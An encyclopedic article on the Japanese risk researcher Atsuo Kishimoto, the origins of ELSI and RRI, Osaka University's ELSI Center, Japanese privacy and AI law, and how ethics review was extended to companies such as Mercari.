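# Atsuo Kishimoto on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) and responsible research and innovation

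## Where ELSI and RRI came from, and who Kishimoto is

Atsuo Kishimoto (born 1970) is a Japanese risk researcher and the founding director of Osaka University's Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues (the ELSI Center). ELSI refers to the ethical, legal and social issues that a new technology raises, such as whether it is safe, who is responsible when it fails, how it affects privacy, and whether it treats some people worse than others. Kishimoto argues that new technologies, especially AI and data services, run into problems in Japan because the country lacks the know-how to deal with these issues. He also works with responsible research and innovation (RRI), a younger and mainly European idea that aims to steer research towards social values while the research is under way. Both terms began as labels in science funding, and people use them in several senses, which has caused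 much confusion about whether RRI has replaced ELSI.

### A share of the genome budget

The term ELSI goes back to a press conference on 1 October 1988. The molecular biologist James Watson had just become head of the Human Genome Project, a $3 billion American effort to read all of human DNA, which the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy ran together. Watson said that 3% of the project's research money should go to studying its "ethical, legal and social implications", according to Web Akashi's *第12回 ELSIとデジタル立憲主義* (2026), an essay on ELSI and digital constitutionalism in a Japanese publisher's web magazine. This was unusual because the project would be funding research that might slow it down. The "I" at first stood for "implications", but in Japan it now usually stands for "issues".

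The ELSI programme started with the genome project in 1990. Its researchers were to anticipate the problems that would arise in a society that could read its members' genes, and prepare for them. An insurer or employer who learns of someone's inherited risk of disease, for example, has a reason to turn that person away. In his slides *ELSIセンター概要説明・これまでの歩み* (an overview of the ELSI Center and its history), Kishimoto adds that the 3% applied to the money for outside researchers, that the share later rose to "at least 5%", and that several ELSI research centres developed with this funding. He also credits the programme with leading to the US law against genetic discrimination, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. Congress passed it only in 2008, however, and Kishimoto does not trace the steps in between, so it is safer to count the programme as one contributor among several. National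 projects in nanotechnology and brain science later took the same approach.

### From ELSA to RRI in Europe

The European Union took up the idea as ELSA, with "aspects" in place of "implications". In *ELSI／RRI概念を工学する* ("Engineering the concepts of ELSI and RRI"), Takuto Enomoto (2025), a philosopher who was on the ELSI Center's staff when he wrote it, traces what followed through the EU's framework programmes, the multi-year budgets from which it funds research. ELSA entered with the fourth programme (1994–1998). Such work got its own heading, "Science and Society", in the sixth (2002–2006), which became "Science in Society" in the seventh (2007–2013).

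By then ELSA had critics in Brussels, who wanted more of the people affected by a technology to take part and ethical oversight to adapt as research progressed. In May 2011 the European Commission held its first workshop on RRI. That November René von Schomberg, a scholar of science and technology who worked at the Commission, published the edited volume that most later definitions start from. He described RRI as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and other members of society respond to one another, considering whether an innovation and the way it is developed are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. The Commission then made RRI a core concept of its eighth programme, Horizon 2020 (2014–2020).

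The current programme, Horizon Europe, has no such explicit funding item for RRI. Enomoto takes this to mean that RRI now applies across the whole programme, and he points out that applicants still have to address it. That reading is generous, because a principle without its own funding is easier to treat as a formality.

Von Schomberg's description is too loose to measure a project against, and people tried to make it more precise in two ways. In 2012 the Commission drew up a list of six "keys": gender, science education, engagement, open access, ethics and governance. According to Enomoto, Richard Owen and colleagues found that these were simply the existing headings of the Science in Society programme. When the Commission set indicators for RRI in 2015, it kept five of the keys and moved governance to a separate level, because its experts had found it hard to turn into a work programme.

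Scholars more often use the four dimensions that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed in a 2013 paper on a framework for responsible innovation. Anticipation means thinking early about what a technology might do, including its unintended effects. Reflexivity means researchers examine their own assumptions and purposes. Inclusion brings in people from outside the laboratory and their ways of framing the problem. Responsiveness is the capacity to change course when any of this gives reason to. Ryuma Shineha (2021), in *萌芽的科学技術に関わるELSI／RRIアセスメントのアプローチ構築*, a conference paper on assessing emerging technologies, traces this thinking to the dispute over genetically modified organisms and to the talk of "responsible development" in American nanotechnology programmes.

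Enomoto proposes reconciling the two lists by treating the keys as what RRI works on and the dimensions as the attitude people should bring to that work. This is a sensible way to resolve a confusion that the Commission partly caused by calling its keys "dimensions" for a while in 2014. Some later writers have combined the two lists and counted nine elements of RRI.

### Did RRI replace ELSI?

Because RRI succeeded ELSA, many writers call RRI "post-ELSI" and treat ELSI as out of date. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by ELSI. Enomoto distinguishes three meanings.

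Taken literally, ELSI is a set of issues, which a company can list, study, solve or ignore. Ethicists and lawyers use the word this way when they complain that they have always worked on what people now call ELSI. But people also speak of "doing ELSI", by which they mean analysing the issues early, discussing them and finding the technology a proper place in society. Sometimes ELSI means the particular programmes that American and European funders paid for from 1990 into the 2000s.

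The EU replaced its ELSA funding programme with one under the RRI label, but the issues are still relevant and work on them continues, in places under the old name. Enomoto notes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began appointing ELSI specialists in 2024.

He then defines RRI in terms of ELSI. *A*(n₁, …, nᵢ) is a list of attitudes, all of which must be present, and *T*(m₁, …, mₖ) is a list of targets, joined by "or". RRI is the activity of dealing with ELSI (the issues) in the manner *A* and with a focus on *T*. For the European version, *A* contains anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness, and *T* contains the five keys. If both lists are empty, the definition reduces to ELSI as an activity. On this definition, RRI is narrower than ELSI because it adds requirements, whereas the literature usually presents it as broader.

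Enomoto answers the obvious objection that RRI covers the whole research process and ELSI only its products. Enomoto argues that the scale of a practice has nothing to do with the breadth of a concept, and that even the old ELSI programmes were not limited to products.

He keeps the lists open because innovation that would hardly count as RRI under the EU's lists can count when local attitudes and targets are filled in. Wakunuma and colleagues, whose work he discusses, describe one such case in Malawi, where grassroots innovation responds to the needs of rural livelihoods and has little to do with government policy.

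The drawback is that the definition becomes very loose. Enomoto reads Japan's 2020 quantum technology strategy as having an RRI perspective because it approaches social issues with certain values in mind, although it does not explicitly mention ELSI or RRI. It is hard to think of a national technology strategy that would fail that test. His conclusion also suits an institute with ELSI in its name. But the distinction between issues, activity and past programmes still holds without the formula, and other scholars, including Hub Zwart and colleagues in 2014, had already argued that ELSA and RRI differ mainly in emphasis.

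### ELSI in Japan

Japan used the term ELSI for a long time without doing much ELSI research. Kishimoto says that the term circulated mainly in the life sciences, either as a synonym for bioethics or as a catch-all for "everything except the technology", and that for many years there was almost no money for ELSI research. No Japanese project had a funding rule like Watson's 3% that could support an ELSI profession.

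Japan did include ELSI in its official plans. Under a 1995 law, the government draws up a Science and Technology Basic Plan every five years. The third plan (2006–2010) had a section on responsible efforts to deal with ethical, legal and social issues. According to Web Akashi, this emphasis lasted until the fifth plan and has been weaker since. The sixth plan, of 2021, still calls for knowledge that combines the natural sciences with the humanities and social sciences, so that Japan can handle the ELSI of new technologies. The law did not cover the humanities until an amendment took effect in April 2021.

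Interest then moved from biology to data. Osaka University's *人文社会科学の知見を活かしたELSI共創研究* (2023), a summary of the ELSI Center's research, attributes this to a run of public backlashes (*enjō*, sudden waves of online and media criticism) against data businesses and uses of AI, and to the growing speed of technical change. Osaka opened its centre in 2020, and other universities followed, including Chuo University in Tokyo. An essay in Web Akashi now describes an "ELSI boom". It warns that unless researchers can say what the ethical, legal and social viewpoints each contribute, ELSI research can become a way of avoiding responsibility for putting a technology into use.

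### From chemicals to data

Kishimoto came to ELSI from economics and risk assessment rather than bioethics or philosophy. He took his doctorate in economics at Kyoto University in 1998 and spent the next sixteen years at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large state research institute. There he specialised in risk assessment and in the economic analysis of environmental, safety and health regulation, according to the profile *KISHIMOTO Atsuo* from CiDER, Osaka University's infectious disease research centre. He first studied chemical substances and nanomaterials. People with this training expect to ask, before a product is released, what harm it could do, how likely the harm is and what a countermeasure would cost, and they expect some risk to remain afterwards.

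The earthquake of March 2011 and the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant led him to study radiation and natural disasters. He moved to the University of Tokyo's school of public policy in 2014 and to Osaka University in 2017, where he joined the Institute for Datability Science (part of the university's D3 Center since 2024) and turned to AI and data. He also joined the Radiation Council of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2017. His research interests now include regulatory impact assessment, which estimates a rule's effects before the government adopts it, and privacy impact assessment, which does the same for a planned use of personal data.

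In the Osaka University ELSI Center's *Interview with Kishimoto Atsuo, Director of the ELSI Center (2)* (2021), he described this path as a move from the environment, safety and health to matters that are harder to quantify, such as privacy and human rights. He acknowledged that his own work had changed, but he also concluded from the growth of risk research that the range of "things we want to protect" has widened and diversified. One person's career, or even one field's history, is weak evidence that a whole society has changed, but the remark does explain his later interests. A toxicologist can look for a dose below which a chemical does no measurable harm, but nobody has such a figure for an invasion of privacy. An assessor who wants to cover privacy needs help from lawyers, ethicists and the people whose data it is.

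### The ELSI Center

The ELSI Center, which Osaka University founded in April 2020, grew out of that data work. The Institute for Datability Science paired researchers who held large amounts of data with others who knew how to analyse them. In *大阪大学 社会技術共創研究センター（通称ELSIセンター）の目指していること*, a talk on the centre's aims, Kishimoto (2022) recalls joining the projects that were likely to raise problems with personal data and privacy.

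The ELSI Center's Japanese name does not contain the word ELSI. It translates roughly as "research centre for the co-creation of social technology". The centre's launch flyer, *ELSIセンター、始めました* (2020), defines "social technology" as the efforts that connect science and technology with society, which the centre means to develop together with the people concerned. In the Osaka University ELSI Center's *About us*, Shojiro Nishio, then the university's president, made the official case that science in this century has to serve as a public good, and that researchers must therefore identify and address ELSI early if their work is to succeed. Watson's programme had looked as if it might slow research, whereas Nishio presented ELSI as a condition of getting research done at all. His argument is easier to make to a university and its funders, but it leaves less room to conclude that a project should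 stop.

The Osaka University ELSI Center's *Organizational Chart* describes the work of the centre's three divisions. General Research studies how ELSI arise at each stage from the laboratory to everyday use, and what forms of governance suit them. Collaborative Research runs workshops and conveys citizens' views to companies and government agencies. Practice Research works directly with scientists and businesses developing new technologies, looking for problems early and assessing the technologies' impact. All three also teach, and aim to train people to do ELSI work in industry, the public sector and universities.

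In March 2025 the centre had three division heads and 20 staff, according to the ELSI Center's annual report, *年次報告書 2024* (2026). Another 42 members had their main post elsewhere in the university, and 23 were visiting. Their fields range from robot law and clinical philosophy to musicology and face recognition. Kishimoto was still director then, and he also headed Practice Research, the largest division, with eleven of the 20 staff. He kept publishing in the centre's report series, ELSI NOTE, through December 2025.

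## Kishimoto's concept of ELSI and why he says Japan needs it

Kishimoto changes the older idea of ELSI by applying it to every new technology, instead of mainly to the life sciences, and by treating ethics (E), law (L) and society (S) as separate kinds of norm that can conflict. *What is ELSI?*, a short Osaka University statement he signed on 1 April 2020, defines ELSI as "all non-technical issues" that arise when people develop a new technology and bring it into society.

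### Three kinds of norm

Kishimoto uses "society" to mean public opinion, which changes quickly, and "ethics" to mean the norms that a society ought to rely on. Ethics is stable in the short term but changes over the long term. It is the basis of law, so lawmakers should keep reviewing the law against it. Public opinion also influences the law. Kishimoto calls this a rough division in his slides for Osaka University.

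The division matters in practice because companies usually have departments for law and society but not for ethics. In slides from March 2025, also for Osaka University, Kishimoto pairs law with court precedents and the legal department, and society with trends in opinion and the public relations department. Many companies have no staff or department in charge of ethics, according to Osaka University (2024).

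Companies have so far relied on law and public opinion to decide which of the things they can do are acceptable. Kishimoto thinks AI has made this harder, because companies with plenty of data and better machine learning can, or at least seem able to, model almost anything. He considers a use acceptable only if it is beneficial and its risk to society and to the people who supply the data is small enough.

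A new technology can open a gap in all three norms. When cheap drones spread, aviation law had no adequate rules for small unmanned aircraft. New transplant and reproductive techniques needed new ethical norms, and the spread of cameras at the end of the 19th century led to the idea of a right to privacy. Kishimoto's other examples include electric scooters, remote work and alcohol-free beer.

Kishimoto describes two patterns that follow from such gaps. Sometimes a company obeys the law but fails because its product is unethical or unacceptable to the public. His example is a plan to film people at Osaka Station. Sometimes no suitable law exists yet, as with early drones. Kishimoto considers this inevitable because technology changes far faster than legislators can revise laws (the pacing problem).

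### The Osaka Station cameras

In November 2013 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute, announced an experiment with 92 video cameras in the Osaka Station building. More than 800,000 rail passengers used the station each day. NICT wanted to test whether software could measure the flow of people well enough to help with evacuation in a disaster. It planned to start with a few dozen volunteers at night, in joint research with Osaka University, where Kishimoto did not yet work. It would then film the general public for several days at a time, several times a year, over about two years.

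The software would turn a passer-by's face, gait or clothing into a set of numbers. It could follow one person through the building by matching these numbers between cameras. NICT planned to delete the images within 10 seconds, the numbers by the start of the next business day and the individual routes within about a week. The railway company JR West and the building's operator would receive only statistics on how many people moved from one place to another.

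Newspapers began reporting concerns in December. On 5 March 2014 a citizens' group opposed to surveillance asked NICT to cancel the experiment, and six days later NICT postponed it. The city council then called for a careful review.

Kishimoto described the case to Kiichiro Inui (2023), who interviewed him for a magazine on university management. In his account, public alarm ended the project, and an outside committee later found no legal problem but a severe lack of explanation. The committee's conclusion was more conditional. In its report, *調査報告書* (Kikuchi, Ishii and colleagues, 2014), it found that the experiment would not unlawfully infringe privacy as long as NICT informed the public properly. Passengers could easily mistake the cameras for security cameras, and the committee warned that leaving them unlabelled would come close to covert filming and might be illegal. It also doubted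 NICT's assurance that the processed data could not identify anyone.

Explanation was therefore partly a legal requirement, so the case is a less clear example of "lawful but unacceptable" than Kishimoto's summary suggests. It still shows that a project with a defensible legal basis can meet strong opposition. Better publicity might not have prevented this. NICT's chronology of the dispute, *これまでの経緯*, records that some people asked for a clear explanation, while others objected to any filming without consent. Rail passengers could hardly avoid the building, so the committee also told NICT to give people a way to avoid the cameras.

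### The argument for Japan

Kishimoto argues that new technologies open gaps in ethics, law and public opinion. Legislators cannot close the legal gap in time, and companies cannot plan around public opinion because social media has made it unstable and very hard to predict. Kishimoto told Inui that ethics, by contrast, is stable enough for now to serve as a compass, though it is not eternal truth. He concludes that organisations have to reason from ethics themselves, and he thinks Japan lacks the methods and trained people to do so.

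This missing know-how is the "social technology" in the ELSI Center's Japanese name. His slides for Osaka University include ethical guidelines, checklists, risk assessments, and ways to show a technology's benefits and involve outsiders in decisions. They also include lobbying and evidence-backed requests to change regulations. A company that finds a rule unsuitable is supposed to argue for a better one instead of waiting.

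Kishimoto says that Japanese companies generally take "compliance" to mean following the law and public opinion (Kishimoto and Shu 2020, *No ELSI, no data business?!*, an interview on the website of the advertising company Dentsu). In his view, they have not worked out what they themselves want to protect, so a scandal takes them by surprise.

He blames the same lack of know-how for the opposite failure, in which nothing new gets done. In his slides for Osaka University, he imagines an office where someone asks, "What if something happens?" Others ask what the ministries are saying, what competitors are doing, and whether the project resembles one that recently caused a public backlash. They then suspend the research until somebody else settles the question, without trying to work out how large the risk is or what would reduce it.

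Kishimoto sees a similar problem in regulation. In his 2021 interview with the Osaka University ELSI Center, he said foreseeable risks often go unaddressed until something goes wrong, and new rules then follow even when such events are extremely rare. Some developers avoid studying safety because critics treat the study itself as a sign that the technology is dangerous.

In *新興技術の社会実装としてみたEdTechのELSI*, a talk on educational technology, Kishimoto (2022) says that people once assumed an unfamiliar technology was safe, but since about 2000 they have assumed it is dangerous until someone convincingly shows otherwise. He told Dentsu's website that some companies have even asked the government to regulate them so that they can point to compliance as a stamp of approval.

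These are a practitioner's observations, and Kishimoto gives few numbers to support them. It would be hard to count the projects that companies quietly dropped, or the foreseeable risks they dealt with before anyone noticed. Most of the argument would apply in any country. Only the shortage of methods and people is specific to Japan, and he supports this with some institutional history. According to *What is ELSI?*, a large Japanese project on genetic medicine set up an ELSI working group in 2003, but the committee that replaced it had only part-time members. The American ELSI centres date from 2004 onwards.

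He also sees an advantage in Japan's late start. In *Emerging technologies and the policy vacuum* (Kishimoto, 2019), a talk he gave while the government was preparing its Moonshot research programme, he argued that Japan could learn from 30 years of American experience and 20 years of European experience instead of repeating the same debates.

### Privacy law and the ban on improper use

Kishimoto argues that privacy law itself now requires companies to exercise more judgement. He says that Japan's personal information law originally consisted of formal rules, which make it easy for outsiders to see whether a company has complied. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, puts more weight on substantive rules, which require a company to weigh the benefits of a use of data against its harms and keep that use proportionate.

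In his slides for Osaka University, Kishimoto argues that Japan's law is moving in the same direction and that this shift is hard to avoid. His main evidence is a ban on improper use that the Diet, Japan's parliament, added in 2020, which forbids businesses from using personal information in ways that may encourage or induce illegal or unjust acts. A company cannot use a checklist to settle what "unjust" means, and courts normally take years to work out the meaning of such a rule case by case. Kishimoto concludes that before releasing a product, a company must assess the risks, reduce them, and show for itself that no ethically unacceptable risk remains.

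The Osaka Station committee had noticed the weakness of formal rules six years before the ban. Kikuchi and colleagues explained that the law protects information that identifies a particular person because officials can apply this test quickly, and because the law's drafters assumed the test would protect people's rights well enough. The committee wrote that this assumption was breaking down by 2014.

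The committee also gave an example of substantive reasoning when it asked whether the experiment had a legitimate purpose, whether the cameras suited that purpose, and whether the benefits justified the intrusion. This was legal analysis, however, and Kishimoto's legal and ethical norms overlap here. A company that has to comply with the 2020 ban needs someone who can weigh interests and give reasons, and a good privacy lawyer might do this as well as an ethicist. A broadly worded ban also covers technologies that did not exist when the Diet passed it, which eases the pacing problem but leaves companies less sure of what they may do.

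### What consumers and data workers told Dentsu

Dentsu and the ELSI Center surveyed consumers and data workers on 20–24 December 2021. They screened 20,000 people in their twenties to sixties across Japan and gave the main questionnaire to 1,000 people involved in data business. Dentsu is a partner of the centre and has worked with Osaka University on ELSI since 2019. Its researcher Shu, who presented the results with Kishimoto and the ethicist Yusuke Nagato, is also visiting faculty at the centre. Dentsu and the centre help companies write data guidelines, so they have an interest in companies taking ELSI seriously.

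Kishimoto, Nagato and Shu (2022) report in *Understanding the ELSI Awareness of Consumers and Data Business Professionals* that about 20% of consumers and 43% of data workers knew the term ELSI. About 65% of consumers did not check terms of service and privacy policies, and another 6% did not know what these were. Kishimoto admitted that he, too, often agrees without checking. Clicking "I agree" is therefore poor evidence that a user accepts what a company does with their data.

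A majority of consumers felt some resistance to every use of their data except receiving information during accidents and disasters, while data workers were less resistant. The Osaka Station plan had a disaster-related purpose and still alarmed people, so a purpose that people support may not make up for filming them without consent. But the comparison is loose, because receiving information in an emergency is very different from walking past cameras every day.

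The data workers in the survey gave legal issues the highest priority in their current work, followed by ethical ones. Among future challenges, they ranked ethics first, society second and law last. Kishimoto attributes this to traditional Japanese companies' view of law as imposed from outside, which they obey but rarely try to shape. The ranking fits his claim that companies need help with ethics. But workers who expect ethics to be a challenge do not necessarily lack the skill to deal with it, and a survey of Japan alone cannot show that companies elsewhere do better.

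The respondents also split roughly in half over whether ethics is something to aim for as far as possible or something people must strictly obey.

### Is ethics stable enough to guide companies?

This disagreement is a problem for the idea of ethics as a compass, and some of Kishimoto's own remarks make it worse. In the interview by Kishimoto and Shu, he says that Europeans and Americans both appeal to human rights but reach opposite conclusions about selling personal data. Europeans see the trade as a serious violation and often compare it to organ trafficking, while Americans put individual liberty first and ask what is wrong with selling one's own property. He adds that Japan is only beginning to ask what its own ethics should be.

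His account of gaps raises another difficulty. If a new technology can develop faster than ethics as well as law, companies cannot always rely on ethics when the law has no answer. The first people to carry cameras in public had no settled right to privacy to guide them, because the camera prompted the idea of such a right.

Kishimoto's claim that ethics is more stable than public opinion is plausible, but a value can be stable and still too general to settle a case. Two people who both care about human dignity may disagree about whether a station should use face recognition. Ethical reasoning is useful even so, because it can make a company state what it wants to protect, rule out some options and give reasons that others can challenge.

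Companies may also use ethics to excuse their own conduct. Kishimoto says in the same interview that something may clearly violate current compliance standards and still be right ethically or socially. This is sometimes true, but a company with a product to sell is badly placed to judge it. His approach therefore depends on outsiders who can reject the company's judgment.

### Does the law still lag behind AI?

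Japan had no AI law when Kishimoto developed this argument. The government sent a bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025. In *AI新法を読み解く*, a law firm's guide to the bill, Shinnosuke Fukuoka (2025) writes that the government gave two reasons for it: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and the public was increasingly worried about AI. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes the resulting act, which became law that June, as primarily a statement of basic policies.

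The act requires little of companies. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), it has 28 articles, only one of which is in effect addressed to companies, and no penalties. Most of the practical detail is in guidelines, including a set the government adopted in December 2025 and separate business guidelines it last updated in March 2026. In a July 2026 plan, the cabinet promised constant review of the whole system.

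Japan therefore now has an AI law, which weakens Kishimoto's premise more than his conclusion, because companies still have to make most of the difficult judgements themselves. His slides for Osaka University, from about two weeks after the AI bill reached the Diet, repeat the pacing argument without mentioning the bill. Officials can revise guidelines faster than the Diet can amend a law, which helps with the pacing problem. But guidelines may also encourage companies to wait for the government to tell them what to do, a habit Kishimoto criticises.

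The EU's AI Act is a harder test of Kishimoto's argument because it contains binding duties and fines. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they adopted it in 2024. This supports the view that law lags behind technology. But the EU did not follow the pattern Kishimoto describes, in which regulation comes in response to a major accident.

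### Is the concept too broad, and whom does it serve?

Kishimoto's definition is so broad that it can be hard to say what ELSI research is for. The essay in Web Akashi points out that a category containing every non-technical issue need not be limited to ethics, law and society. It also says each viewpoint needs a clear role, which Kishimoto's scheme partly provides. Lawyers can tell a company what it must do now, the public's reaction shows what people will accept, and ethics offers something to rely on when the other two give no clear guidance.

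The word "non-technical" is also a problem. In his talk on educational technology, Kishimoto lists biased training data among the possible ELSI of AI. Engineers have to measure and correct such bias, so it is also a technical issue. Defining it as outside their field gives them an excuse to leave it to others.

The essay raises several practical questions that a definition of ELSI cannot answer, including which projects need ELSI research, how to keep that research independent, and whether its results can force researchers to change or stop a project. The last question matters most, because a company could otherwise commission a careful list of issues and continue the project unchanged.

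Some Japanese scholars of science and technology studies have a different objection. Government policy treats ELSI as a set of problems to solve so that innovation can reach society smoothly. These scholars fear that the humanities and social sciences will become service providers with little influence over what gets built, while scientists feel free to ignore the issues. Much of what Kishimoto says gives them reason to worry. He presents ELSI work as necessary for innovation, and he told Inui that partnerships between industry and the humanities are a "blue ocean", business jargon for a market with little competition.

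But Kishimoto has acknowledged much of this danger himself. In *What is ELSI?*, published by Osaka University, he warns about "ELSIfication", a mocking term for humanities researchers losing their critical stance when they join large science programmes. He accepts that working only to justify a particular technology is not a proper academic attitude, and that researchers in such programmes may have to choose between their integrity and their careers. He also said on Dentsu's website that companies want a stamp of approval from academics, and that researchers who provide only this give up their independence.

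His main safeguard is to do joint research instead of consultancy, so that the centre's researchers can publish what they learn. Publication lets outsiders check the work, but it helps less when a partner chooses the topic or wants to keep an unwelcome finding private. Shu noted in the 2020 interview that competing businesses cannot disclose everything. The critics are right to worry about these incentives. A published case in which the centre advised a partner to stop would be better evidence of independence than a general commitment to publish.

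## Making ethics review the core of RRI, in universities and companies

Kishimoto's plan for getting organisations to reason about ethics builds on research ethics review, in which a committee examines a study before it starts. He presented it in December 2023 at the annual conference of Japan's society for science and technology studies, in a talk titled *研究倫理審査をRRIの中核に位置づける* ("Placing research ethics review at the core of RRI").

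Ethics review is well established in medicine and the life sciences, where researchers follow national guidelines but see it as a tiresome duty. RRI came from Europe as a set of ideals, and although scholars hold it up as the way research ought to be, people have struggled to put it into practice. Joining the two would give RRI a committee, a form and a fixed point when researchers have to answer questions. It would also give ethics review a wider purpose than getting a study approved.

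Kishimoto also had practical reasons for the proposal. Several technology and AI companies had asked him to help set up internal reviews. Three non-medical parts of Osaka University had recently created their own review systems, and the central administration had let them do so on their own. He had also supported ethics reviews of personal data projects at various universities, and the differences between the reviews shocked him.

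### From one study to a technology's whole life

Kishimoto proposes extending ethics review in two ways. It would expand from medicine to other university fields, companies and local governments. It would also cover the whole life cycle of a technology, including its long-term effects, instead of only the start of a study.

Kishimoto uses medicine as his model because it already has checks at most stages. Under the national ethics guidelines for medical research, which the government last amended in August 2026, a committee must give a neutral opinion on a study's ethics and science. Laboratory tests and clinical trials follow, then official approval, and finally surveys of patients after the product goes on sale. The table combines the charts in his December 2023 talk with a later version in his slides for the ELSI University Summit, held at Chuo University in March 2025.

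| Stage | Medicine | Other university research | Companies | Local governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before research | Ethics review under national guidelines | Ethics review, spreading but uneven | Ethics review at some technology firms | None |
| Research and demonstrations | Laboratory tests, clinical trials | No regular check | No regular check | None |
| Entry into use | Official approval | No regular check | Legal and quality departments | None |
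| Everyday use | Post-marketing surveys, hospital ethics committees | No regular check | Recalls | None |
| Long-term effects | No regular check | No regular check | No regular check | None |

Kishimoto wants to fill the gaps with methods that academics have discussed for years, such as citizens' juries, technology assessment and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change). He says most specialists know only their own part of the chart.

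In 2023 Kishimoto said that local governments have no safeguards. By 2025 he was instead asking whether government might be the least protected sector. The softer version is more accurate, because local governments must obey privacy law and answer to elected councils. But neither requirement provides a routine check on a new AI system before staff start using it.

The comparison with medicine is also limited because a regulator approves a particular drug for a stated use, whereas a company can change an app every week. In a life-cycle review of software, reviewers would have to decide which changes are big enough to need another assessment.

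### When the subject of research is data

Ethics review developed for research on people whom researchers meet, examine or interview. Much research now uses records instead, such as phone locations, travel card histories, online purchases and social media posts. The researcher may never have contact with the people concerned. Kishimoto describes this as a move from "human subjects" to "data subjects".

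The likely harms also change, from physical or psychological injury to loss of privacy and discrimination by algorithms. The old model is less suited to these harms because a committee usually asks whether taking part is safe and whether the participants have agreed. Neither question covers someone whom a company later treats worse because of a model built from other people's records. Researchers also disagree about what copyright, website terms of use and personal information rules allow them to do with online material.

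### Uneven standards and academic freedom

Outside medicine, many ethics committees work without guidelines, experts or support, so their decisions depend on their members. Standards therefore differ between universities and between departments of the same university. Kishimoto warns that this makes "ethics review shopping" possible, where researchers look for the committee most likely to approve their study. He does not say how often this happens, and he admits that nobody knows the overall state of review in the humanities and social sciences.

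A single review in advance also does not suit some studies. Interview research often departs from its plan, and its ethical problems tend to arise at publication, so Kishimoto suggests a second review at that point might make sense. Researchers who want to study a disaster cannot wait for a committee each time. Fast-track reviews save time, but they leave even more to the judgement of individuals.

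In his charts, Kishimoto also asks whether wider review would clash with academic freedom, but he leaves the question open. Protecting participants is a clear reason for a committee to refuse a study. If the committee could also refuse one because of what others might do with the results decades later, it could block research that is merely unpopular. Committees could instead be allowed to veto studies only to protect participants and to advise researchers about later effects, though researchers could then ignore that advice.

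The Japan Science and Technology Agency (2020) published a more basic objection in a report on research ethics. It found that independent review of each project before it starts is becoming less suitable for emerging technologies, because there is no established procedure for judging a single project's social effects and both technology and society change quickly. The report favours having researchers design projects together with outsiders. Kishimoto's second extension addresses the timing, since review would continue after a project starts, but it does not address the combined harms of many projects that are each acceptable on their own.

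### Mercari's guidelines

The fullest test of the plan is at Mercari, which runs an online marketplace where people sell things to one another. Its research arm, R4D, works on technologies such as AI, quantum communication and new vehicles. R4D set up an ethics committee in 2019, before the ELSI Center existed, and borrowed most of its guidelines from universities. Staff complained that these were mainly about the life sciences.

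*Updating ethical principles from "for research" to "for research and development"* (Fujimoto, Shikano and Kishimoto, 2021, ELSI NOTE 12) describes how Mercari and the centre rewrote the principles. It starts by comparing ethics review with technology assessment. An ethics committee looks at a study's short-term effects before it begins, then approves or rejects it. Technology assessment looks at the medium- and long-term effects of a technology in use, may involve ordinary citizens, and ends with a list of issues or policy proposals. Fujimoto, Shikano and Kishimoto wanted to combine the two inside a company.

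Mercari's new guidelines, published in June 2021, cover development and use as well as research, and draw on the four dimensions of RRI. Researchers now have to consult a range of people affected by their work and consider its possible effects, including misuse. The guidelines also refer to protecting the "object" of research, which leaves room to discuss animals and even robots.

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a difficulty. A committee could answer yes or no to most of the old requirements, but it is much harder to judge whether a researcher has consulted a sufficiently diverse group or looked far enough ahead. They left this problem for the next stage of the project.

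### What Mercari's committee does

According to Inoue, Higo and colleagues (2024) in *Go Bold な研究開発を支える倫理審査のための申請書導入*, ELSI NOTE 40, the committee normally meets online once a month. It reviews every R4D project before it starts, and again if the project changes substantially. A member of R4D's ethics secretariat chairs it, and the other members come from Mercari departments such as risk, compliance, privacy, security and internal audit. From April 2021, researchers from the centre observed the meetings to find problems.

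They found that committee members rarely raised the two new subjects, consultation and social effects, and relied on a few organisers involved in the joint research to discuss them. R4D staff then extracted about 300 points from the minutes for 2020 to 2022. Questions clustered around conflicts of interest with outside partners, consent forms for user tests, and the handling of personal data. Inoue and colleagues suggest that members asked about what they knew from their own jobs.

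The centre's researchers also compared 31 other review committees in Japan, 20 of them at universities, and found no common format. Eight of these researchers and three R4D staff then designed a new application form, which Mercari has used since July 2022. Applicants have to write about the people affected and the possible harms before the meeting. An 18-part checklist explains what each guideline means in practice.

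Mercari (2024) wanted to avoid both extra work for researchers and reviews that become a formality, but these aims conflict. The company has since added a simplified review, in which members comment in writing and the project goes ahead without a meeting if nobody has a serious concern. That is reasonable for low-risk work, but a concern that members rarely think of will not trigger a meeting.

The first extension of ethics review, from medicine to a company, worked at Mercari, which has a regular committee and a form suited to its research. The evidence for the second extension, to long-term social effects, is much weaker. Mercari wrote these effects into its rules, but its committee had trouble discussing them, and the report has no results showing that the new form solved this. Inoue and colleagues say they still need to work out what kind of discussion social effects require and which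 projects need it most.

### CyberAgent and other companies

CyberAgent, an internet and advertising company, set up a research ethics committee in June 2022. According to Kishimoto, it based its guidelines on the Science Council of Japan's code of conduct for scientists and on health ministry research guidelines. It also brought in outside experts, whereas the listed members of Mercari's committee all work for Mercari. Kishimoto cites CyberAgent as a sign of demand. He mentions no role for the ELSI Center, and CyberAgent is not on the centre's list of partners.

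Such committees were rare when the Mercari project began. Fujimoto and colleagues cite a survey by Japan's ergonomics society in which 18% of companies said they had one. But only 67 organisations or people replied, and companies seldom publish their internal procedures.

### How a partnership starts and what each side gets

The Mercari partnership began with a personal contact. In the spring of 2020 an R4D manager asked Shoichi Fujimoto, who had just joined, whether he knew an academic who could advise on ethics review. Fujimoto emailed Kishimoto, with whom he had worked on nanomaterial safety in a previous job. The two sides started with a six-month trial, which Mercari called "short-term joint research with a small investment".

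In *企業活動に『責任ある研究・イノベーション（RRI）』の考え方を組み込むには？*, a talk on bringing RRI into business, Kishimoto explains that other companies come to the centre through an introduction, its website or an ELSI NOTE. The company gets trained staff and new internal procedures, and the centre gets research material, practical experience and jobs for young researchers.

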